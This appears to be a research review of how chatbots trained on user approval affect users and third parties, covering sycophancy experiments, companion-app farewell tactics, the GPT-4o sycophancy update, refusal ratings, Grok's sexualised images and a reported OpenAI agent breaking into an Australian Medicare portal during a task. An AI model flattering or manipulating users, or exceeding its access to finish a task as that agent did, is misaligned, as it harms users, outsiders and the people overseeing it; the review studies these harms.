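Flattering advice can move people's choices closer together because it still contains information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments, although these differences between conversations were not randomly assigned. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. As their explanation predicts, the gap shrank by 0.29 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.07 among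 the rest. Regular users may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust a chatbot's facts.

Extra flattery removed most of this benefit. The chatbot instructed to build confidence raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and reduced the gap by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Its users made much the same choices as they would have made alone, but they became slightly more confident in their first leaning, whichever way they leaned, by about 0.06 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat.

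### Choices that cost someone else money

Some of the 30 tasks affected other people, and these often involved real money. In the dictator game, a participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubled, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost. In the public-goods game, three people each decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by a fifth before being split equally. Each dollar contributed therefore paid 40 cents to each of the three, so the contributor lost 60 cents while the other two gained 80 cents between them.

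Conlon and Schwardmann pooled these games with other moral and social decisions, such as whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. The table shows the change in the gap compared with no chat, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors. It uses certainty for the two-option tasks.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and social tasks | −0.07 (−0.21 to 0.07) | +0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
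| Other tasks | −0.16 (−0.25 to −0.07) | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.05) |

For the moral and social tasks, the data are compatible with a helpful effect, no effect or a slightly harmful one. Conlon and Schwardmann correctly stress that the difference between the two kinds of task is not statistically significant. But this is weak evidence that the advice worked as well for moral decisions, since the estimate for those decisions is less than half the size and much less certain.

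The gap is also a poor measure of how other people fare. Suppose that the generous half of participants would send a stranger $2 and the other half would send $1. Advice that led everyone to send the same amount would close the gap, but strangers would receive as much as before if that amount were $1.50 and a third less if it were $1. To find an externality, one needs to know how much people gave on average.

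In the pooled results for moral and social tasks, the ordinary chatbot moved both groups slightly towards the option that the researchers had labelled "up", which in the dictator game means sending more. These results give no sign that the chatbot made people more selfish. But they are weak evidence, because both movements were small enough to be chance and "up" does not always mean kinder, as with the inflation policy.

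Two of the published conversations illustrate how flattery could leave other players with less money in such a game. Both participants were leaning towards contributing little to the shared fund. The ordinary chatbot told one that keeping the money would pay best but that the group would gain if people contributed, and that participant put in $1.61. The more flattering chatbot assured the other that protecting their own interests was reasonable, and that participant put in nothing. A contribution of $1.61 gives each of the other players about 64 cents, and they had no say in either conversation. However, two selected examples are not evidence of an average effect, and these two people might have made the same choices without any advice.

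### How far the comparisons explain the clash

The two papers conflict much less if one makes the same comparison in both. Cheng and colleagues compared a more agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one. The closest comparison in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is between its two chatbots, and there too the more agreeable one left people closer to their starting positions, by about 0.18 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring result comes from comparing an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues did not do.

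A neutral chatbot helps to show whether the effect in the earlier comparison came from the sycophantic chatbot or the disapproving one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in conversations about conflicts. To make the neutral chatbot, they had a language model write a reply and then remove any approving language. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. This suggests that a good part of the earlier effect on quarrels may have come from the disapproving chatbot prompting people to make amends when they otherwise would not have. The study is not a direct replication,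 because someone can become less willing to apologise to a friend without blaming the friend more.

The amount of useful information a chatbot has probably matters as well. A chatbot that has the rules of an investment task can give the user new information. After a quarrel, it has only the user's account, so it has less to offer besides encouragement or doubt. The weaker result for moral tasks fits this explanation, but neither paper tested it.

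Finally, Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, many with money at stake, whereas the main results about quarrels are ratings of feelings and intentions. Conlon and Schwardmann's more flattering chatbot increased people's confidence without changing their choices, so ratings may overstate what people go on to do. The letters are better evidence than the ratings because participants had to decide what to write, and the difference in the letters was large.

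Which comparison is more useful depends on the decision. Comparing a chatbot with deciding alone helps someone wondering whether to ask it about a pension, while a developer choosing between two versions needs to compare them with each other. If a candid version would lead a user to apologise to a friend and a flattering one would not, choosing the flattering version leaves the friend worse off than the candid one would, even if it is no worse for the friend than no chatbot. Measuring amplification would require a third comparison, with the same model before it was trained on approval, which neither paper made.

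### Whether people want flattery

The two papers' results also seem to conflict on what users want. Participants in the quarrel experiments rated flattering replies more highly and were more willing to return. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but people had a reason to make that request honestly, because it had a small chance of determining which chatbot they used in a later conversation.

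Ibrahim and colleagues tested the choice more directly by having 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. Participants then said which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

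All three findings are consistent if people prefer a supportive chatbot to a neutral or disapproving one, but lose interest when it becomes more supportive than the products they already know. The subject of the conversation probably matters too, because someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, whereas someone who has just had a row may want the chatbot to take their side.

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude, on good evidence, that competition is not pushing companies towards more flattery. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the main consumer products of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but this imbalance had shown no upward trend since 2024.

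It is less reassuring about the level of flattery that companies have already reached. If developers train on approval, flattery should rise until users stop liking more of it, then level off. At that point companies would be meeting demand, but the demand could still be bad for users or their friends. On the 30 tasks, the ordinary level of flattery did no evident damage, since people decided at least as well as they would have alone. Nobody has shown the same for advice about partners, parents and colleagues, where a third party usually has something to lose.

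### Telling a harm from a change

A chatbot can change what someone does without harming them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which reports nine experiments, distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Manipulation is a "process harm" whenever it bypasses a person's ability to reason. It also causes an "outcome harm" only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change against their own interests. If a chatbot tricks someone into choosing a better pension, for example, they suffer a process harm but not an outcome harm.

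The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health, with or without instructions to use manipulative tactics. A comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side. The model could change people's beliefs and their willingness to act on them, including by committing money. The number of manipulative tactics it used did not reliably predict how much people changed. Because causing participants serious losses would be unethical, the experiments measured changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm, so they do not show that anyone ended up worse off.

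To show an internality, an experiment would also need evidence that users neglected some harm to themselves. The shopping exercise by Liang and colleagues had such evidence, because many customers regretted their purchase once they knew what they had bought. Flattery and companionship involve no such discovery, so any harm has to emerge over time. Yet most research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, as Kirk and colleagues noted in their essay on relationships with AI.

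### Friends after three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues first looked for immediate effects on how people think about their friends and family. They asked 592 people to describe a personal situation and name someone they would normally talk to about it. People who then discussed it with a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand than those who talked to a neutral one, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough, by 0.26 standard deviations.

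A longer trial randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. Its preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale.

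The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social life outside the experiment, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The statistical analysis suggests that this is because the sycophantic chatbot made participants feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. The neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, this gap shrank to 0.13 points, and those for whom it shrank most tended to be less satisfied with their social lives.

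This is the best evidence so far that flattery can harm users in a way they don't foresee. People chose the chatbot for how well it seemed to understand them, and that same quality apparently made their friends seem worse by comparison. If they would have preferred to avoid that effect, it is an internality. But the researchers did not ask whether participants had expected it or would have chosen differently if they had. Some people may also have judged correctly that their friends are poor listeners, in which case being less satisfied with them would not be a mistake.

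The result is also somewhat fragile. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and of the four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI changed. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly affect how well people felt understood by others, how humble they were about their opinions or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. It did not make them feel worse overall than the neutral chatbot did.

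The trial found no sign that friends and family lost users' company, as the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The advice itself may be a greater risk to friends and family, because the sycophantic chatbot's suggestions were more self-centred and users were more inclined to follow them. The trial could not show whether this hurt anyone, because only the users answered questions.

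### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can keep pursuing something that gives less and less pleasure. Looking for this pattern is one way to look for a self-control problem without deciding for people what they ought to enjoy.

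Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, applied the idea to chatbots that try to build a relationship with the user. Such a chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows an interest in the user's life. The researchers controlled how strongly a Llama model did this by adding a fixed pattern v to its internal activations h:

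new activations = h + λv

With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and more personal, and negative values make it colder and more formal. The experiment tested five values between −1 and +1 on 2,028 British adults, who talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot with those who had a cold one, on scales from 0 to 100.

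| Measure | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Feeling declined, faster with warmer chatbots |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Sadness grew, faster with warmer chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Recorded only before and after |

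Liking faded as wanting grew. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants had become sadder about conversations ending while enjoying them less. Survey answers vary for many reasons, so some people would show this pattern by chance, and the figure is not a rate of addiction. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person developed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics.

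These figures depend on a comparison with a deliberately cold chatbot, just as the quarrel results depend on a disapproving one. They do not show how many more people would develop the pattern with a warm chatbot than with an ordinary one. Much of the growth in sadness also came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, and sadness about an ending is a mild form of wanting.

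If wanting without liking led people to spend more time on a chatbot than they thought worthwhile, that would be an internality. The trial could not show this, because the researchers set the schedule. It also found no damage to emotional health after four weeks. The difference in a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.05 either way, and loneliness and social connection did not change significantly. So the trial gives good evidence of a process that could produce an internality, but not of the harm itself. A stronger test would let people use the chatbot freely and offer them limits a day in advance, as Allcott and colleagues did with phone apps.

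The topic of conversation had a less expected effect. People randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics initially found the chatbot more likeable than those assigned to politics, but after a month their emotional health was slightly worse than the politics group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved, while the emotional group had not declined. This comparison is weaker because the separate group was not part of the same random assignment, but it suggests that emotional conversations may have failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm. A user who chose them for their early appeal would not notice the missed benefit.

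The clearest lesson for training is that the timing of ratings matters. A developer who collected ratings after the first session would see an 11-point advantage for relationship-seeking behaviour, but by the twentieth session it would have fallen to 4 points. The cold chatbots became more engaging over the same period. Even at first, more warmth was not always better, as appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. Further training on early approval could therefore move chatbots towards the level of warmth at which people become most attached to them.

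### Loneliness and time spent talking

The trial people most often cite about chatbots and loneliness is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. This made nine groups, all of which used the chatbot.

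Participants on the whole became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Without a comparison group, either change could be due to the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

Their best-known finding is that people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw others less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and their average use ranged from about one minute a day to nearly 28. Someone whose relationship was breaking down that month might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this does not account for changes during the month.

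The comparisons between groups have a less obvious problem, which is that they adjust for time spent, and the voices themselves led people to talk for longer. People spent about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 by text. After the adjustment, Fang and colleagues found that people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. But someone who types for ten minutes a day is probably more attached to the chatbot than someone who talks for ten minutes to a voice that encourages long conversations. Comparing people with equal times therefore compares different kinds of people, which undoes part of the benefit of random assignment.

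None of this rules out an internality. Heavy users may well be giving up evenings with friends for something that leaves them lonelier, but the same figures would appear if loneliness caused the heavy use. The result for the expressive voice is more useful to developers because users were assigned the voice at random, so their own choice of voice can't explain the longer conversations. A company that selected for session length would favour that voice, but the trial doesn't show whether the extra minutes benefited those users.

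The association between heavy use and less contact with others is also the main sign in these longer trials that friends and family might be losing company, but it comes from the part of the data that was not randomised. When people were randomly assigned a more agreeable or warmer chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in the time participants spent with others, and Kirk and colleagues found no change in participants' social connections.

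## Records of deployed systems

Experiments show how chatbots affect people who agree to take part for a few minutes or a few weeks. To find out how often harm occurs in ordinary use, researchers need conversation logs, user ratings and incident reports, most of which AI companies hold. These records contain a lot about users but very little about the people users discuss, so researchers can detect internalities more easily than externalities, regardless of which is more common.

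### How often conversations go wrong

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries of similar cases.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that conflicted with their values. This is close to an internality, because the standard is what the user would endorse. But the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower the user in these ways, from none to severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as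 severe.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common kind, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of all use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations with severe potential for false beliefs.

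Tests designed to provoke harm produce very different results. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in simulated conversations and found that they avoided harmful behaviour towards users in only 53.1% of evaluations. The two studies used different models and standards, so their figures do not contradict each other. Tests designed to provoke harm are also a poor guide to how often it occurs in real use.

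Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or lost money because of it. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. They later regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held them.

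Many of these conversations also put other people at risk. The false beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and the moral judgements about people in the user's life. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and told some users to leave them. If Claude was wrong and the user left, the partner lost a relationship because of a conversation they knew nothing about. The transcripts don't show how often this happened, because they contain only the user's account.

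The study leaves out the clearest externalities. Before rating the conversations, the researchers removed those in which users showed malicious intent, on the reasonable ground that a chatbot should not empower such people. This would have excluded a user who admitted that the accusation against his neighbour was false. The study is good evidence about harm to users, but it cannot show whether that harm is more common than harm to others.

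### Which conversations users liked

The same researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds and across subject areas. The share was also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on advice or adopted a judgement that conflicted with their own values, and many of these users had expressed regret. These results fit the idea that users approve of harmful advice until they notice the harm.

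However, the comparison is across different conversations, so it does not show how the same user would have rated a better reply. Someone who comes to a chatbot for comfort may give higher ratings than someone whose code does not run.

The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues note that Anthropic released new models at about that time but do not attribute the rise to any one cause. The people who leave ratings may have changed. The share can also rise because other complaints disappear. Suppose 5% of rated conversations have this potential, or 50 of 1,000. If a better model then eliminates 300 complaints about faulty code, the share rises to about 7%, although the number with this potential is still 50.

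To find out whether training would reinforce the problem, the researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples of them. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the samples grew.

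There were usually better replies to choose from. If half of all replies to a prompt are disempowering, for example, the chance that 32 independent replies are all disempowering is about one in four billion. By the rule for light training, the flat result suggests that disempowering replies scored about the same as the others on average. This preference model was therefore probably safer than raw thumbs-up ratings would have been, but it gave users little protection. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes gave very similar ones different labels.

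Sharma and colleagues suggest another explanation for the high ratings, that people may really want to defer. Patients defer to doctors, and a person who asks a chatbot to word a difficult message may want a good message more than practice at writing one. If she would still be glad of the help after thinking it over, her rating is accurate and there is no internality. The users who wrote that they regretted their messages evidently feel differently, but they give the same rating as the satisfied users before the regret sets in.

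Some users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described testing the chatbot with deliberately weak business ideas or asking a rival chatbot the same question. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation. One user worried that ChatGPT was encouraging people to drop the friends who were trying to help them. The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they mostly missed users who were misled without noticing.

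### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a company tracing a change in its chatbot to user approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

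The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering reply by 2 points. If ratings make up 20% of the total weight, the honest reply still leads by 0.4, but at 40% the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and the model would learn to prefer it.

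This is unusually direct evidence of amplification in a product that millions of people used, but it is not conclusive because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. It later said this was "the wrong call". In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

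OpenAI's safety checks at the time were better suited to catching externalities than harm to users themselves. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, whose victims are often other people. The company also tested answers about subjects such as suicide, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

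Its account contains little about anyone else. A chatbot that fuels anger and urges impulsive action probably caused some trouble for users' partners and colleagues during those few days, but they had no way to rate its responses.

### Apps that discourage goodbyes

Tangermann reports in *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You* that five of the six companion apps audited by De Freitas and colleagues used emotional tactics when users said goodbye. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose).

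The tactics can work only if people say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of real conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those on Flourish. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest. An app therefore has the most opportunities to use these tactics on its most engaged users, who may already find it hardest to stop.

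People seem to notice the cruder tactics. In another experiment by the same researchers, manipulative farewells made participants more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. This may limit what companies gain. The researchers also observe that companion app sessions last as long as video game sessions, but that the apps lose many of their users over time. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, this combination is a likely sign of moreish content.

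The audit is good evidence that these products put pressure on people who want to leave. It does not show whether the behaviour came from training on engagement, from instructions or from the original training text. Because its users were simulated, it also cannot show whether real users regret staying up late.

### How users rate refusals

Approval could protect outsiders if users liked chatbots that refused to harm other people. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) tested this with nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors see two answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the other answer was an ordinary one.

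Part of this is disappointment at getting no answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, also won only 16% of the time. After adjusting for the models involved and for features such as length, Pasch found that a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal lowered it by 37.

Many of the ethical refusals protected nobody. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no harm in 70% of the prompts, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters had good reason to mark these refusals down. The table compares them with refusals of requests that the tool flagged. A request can be flagged in more than one category.

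| Type of request | Ethical refusals | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Harassment | 98 | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| Hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Illicit activity | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

Harassment and hate are the categories most likely to involve a victim outside the conversation. Voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals in these categories, but the refusals still lost far more often than they won. Some of this apparent tolerance may come from ties, which are likely when both models refuse. The numbers are also small. Many visitors come to the site to test models, and someone who really wanted his neighbour evicted would probably be less tolerant of a refusal.

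These votes suggest that when users ask for something harmful, they tend to approve of responses that harm outsiders. Training on the votes would reduce needless refusals, which is good for users, but it would also reduce refusals that protect other people.

Asking people directly about ethics may not solve the problem. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants judged whether a chatbot's response was ethically appropriate. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their judgements, and the presence of harmful intentions in the user explained 0.04%. Participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. If raters pay this little attention to the user's intentions, their ratings will reflect little of the risk to a third party.

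Better wording makes users like refusals slightly more. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more often, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models mostly refuse on moral grounds and seldom soften the message. In *When AI Says “I Am Unable to Answer”* (2026), adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants were still more satisfied with made-up answers. This dislike of refusals can therefore harm users, who get false answers, as well as the people a refusal would have protected.

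Developers can also replace human voters with AI judges. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models rated ethical refusals more favourably than people did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. AI judges might therefore protect outsiders better than users' votes would, but they might also reward the needless refusals that users rightly dislike.

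### Whether users leave after a refusal

A company that trains on engagement instead of votes may also learn to refuse less. It is hard to measure how many users a refusal drives away, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the chatbot does. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way round this. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes grant it. Comparing near-identical requests is then a little like running an experiment. The quantity that Kireyev estimated is

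effect of refusal = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here T is 1 if the chatbot refused the user's opening request. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for a reply that is not a refusal. E is the average over the conversations in which the chatbot refused.

Thirteen samples of conversations were large enough for precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment changed the estimates a great deal for some models. Users of Koala-13b, for example, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points of that seemed to be due to the refusal itself, and even those could be due to chance.

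In a sample of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages sent after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. A system that learned from conversation length would count this persistence as engagement, although the people who persist may be the ones the refusal was meant to stop. The logs come from research websites that attract enthusiasts, and Kireyev warns against applying the exact figures to consumer products. The study also did not check whether granting the requests would have hurt anyone.

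Users can also go elsewhere when a model refuses to answer. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimate that strict rules at the leading companies allow weaker, downloadable models to compete for risky requests. A company that protects outsiders therefore loses some business to companies that do not, much as a manufacturer that pays to prevent pollution loses buyers to cheaper rivals.

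### Images that users asked for

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to show women in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok produced over nine days were sexualised images of women.

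The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions. One person may appear in many images, and some images show invented people or people who had consented, so neither estimate is a count of victims. But even if only a small fraction of the images showed real people who had not consented, the number of victims would be very large. In January 2026, xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

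This is the same problem as the false accusation, on a much larger scale. The user gets the picture he asked for, and the woman in it is harmed. Approval ratings would have recorded only his satisfaction. Researchers could count the images because Grok published them, but outsiders could not count images made by a private app.

The episode is strong evidence that many people will use an AI system to harm others if it lets them, but much weaker evidence of amplification. A company decides which requests its system will refuse, and an image generator with loose rules could produce such pictures without any training on approval. Given how users rate refusals, though, such training would be more likely to loosen the rules than tighten them.

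### A break-in that nobody is known to have wanted

An AI system can also harm outsiders without being asked to. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed non-public files as well as public ones.

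Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline of the break-in. The agent found that it could use a public reporting page to run its instructions on the server without an account or password, and it reached four government systems in all. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

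The Grok user wanted the harmful image itself, whereas the agent here seems to have treated someone else's server as a means of finishing its task. OpenAI found the break-in among its training and evaluation records, so there may have been no customer. Any customer would probably have seen only the finished research and been pleased with it.

Better knowledge of what users want would not reliably prevent this kind of harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, a system scored on only some of the things people care about will sacrifice the rest when that raises its score. This may explain the incident, but a single case is not enough to establish the cause or how common such break-ins are.

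The case shows how incomplete incident records can be. The victim was a national government with its own security agency, yet it learned of the break-in from the company responsible. Its staff then took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian technology magazine Information Age, describes further delays in Canberra. A small business or an individual would be even less likely to find out.

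### Harm too thinly spread to report

Some externalities are so small for each person that nobody would report them. If a chatbot gives thousands of students the same good idea for an essay, each student may benefit, but readers get less variety. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies that found this kind of uniformity. In one, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Essays by different people became more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3.

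This study comes closer than any of the incidents to showing that training on approval increased a harm to other people. The evidence is still weak, because InstructGPT had also learned from examples of good answers, and both models are now very old. The study used a controlled writing task, so it does not show how much variety the public has lost. Uniformity is also not always bad, since few readers want variety in the instructions for a medicine.

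Large amounts of generated text can do more obvious harm. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program that transfers data for a vast number of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In January 2026 their leader, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end, after AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist had taken up much of the volunteers' time. This probably happened mainly because such reports had become so easy to write. But training a chatbot on its users' approval does little to make it write fewer of them, because a sender who hopes to be paid will judge a report by how convincing it looks, and the volunteers who have to check it never rate the chatbot.

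## Laws and company rules tried so far

Since 2025, several governments have written rules to stop chatbots and social media from harming their users, and the strictest of these rules protect only children. This is consistent with Mill, who exempted children from his rule against coercing people for their own good. Rules against harming people other than the user usually protect victims of any age, but only from a few kinds of harm, chiefly sexual images.

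### Notices and break reminders

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

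New York has had a similar law since November 2025, but its notices go to adults too. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an app must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours afterward, that they are not talking to a human. Alex Bores, a state lawmaker, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that these notices interrupt the process of becoming attached to a chatbot.

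A notice that the user is talking to an AI may do little. The participants in the month-long British trial knew they were talking to a chatbot, and those who used a relationship-seeking one still grew sadder about conversations ending. In the experiments on quarrels, flattery had the same effect whether people thought it came from a human or an AI.

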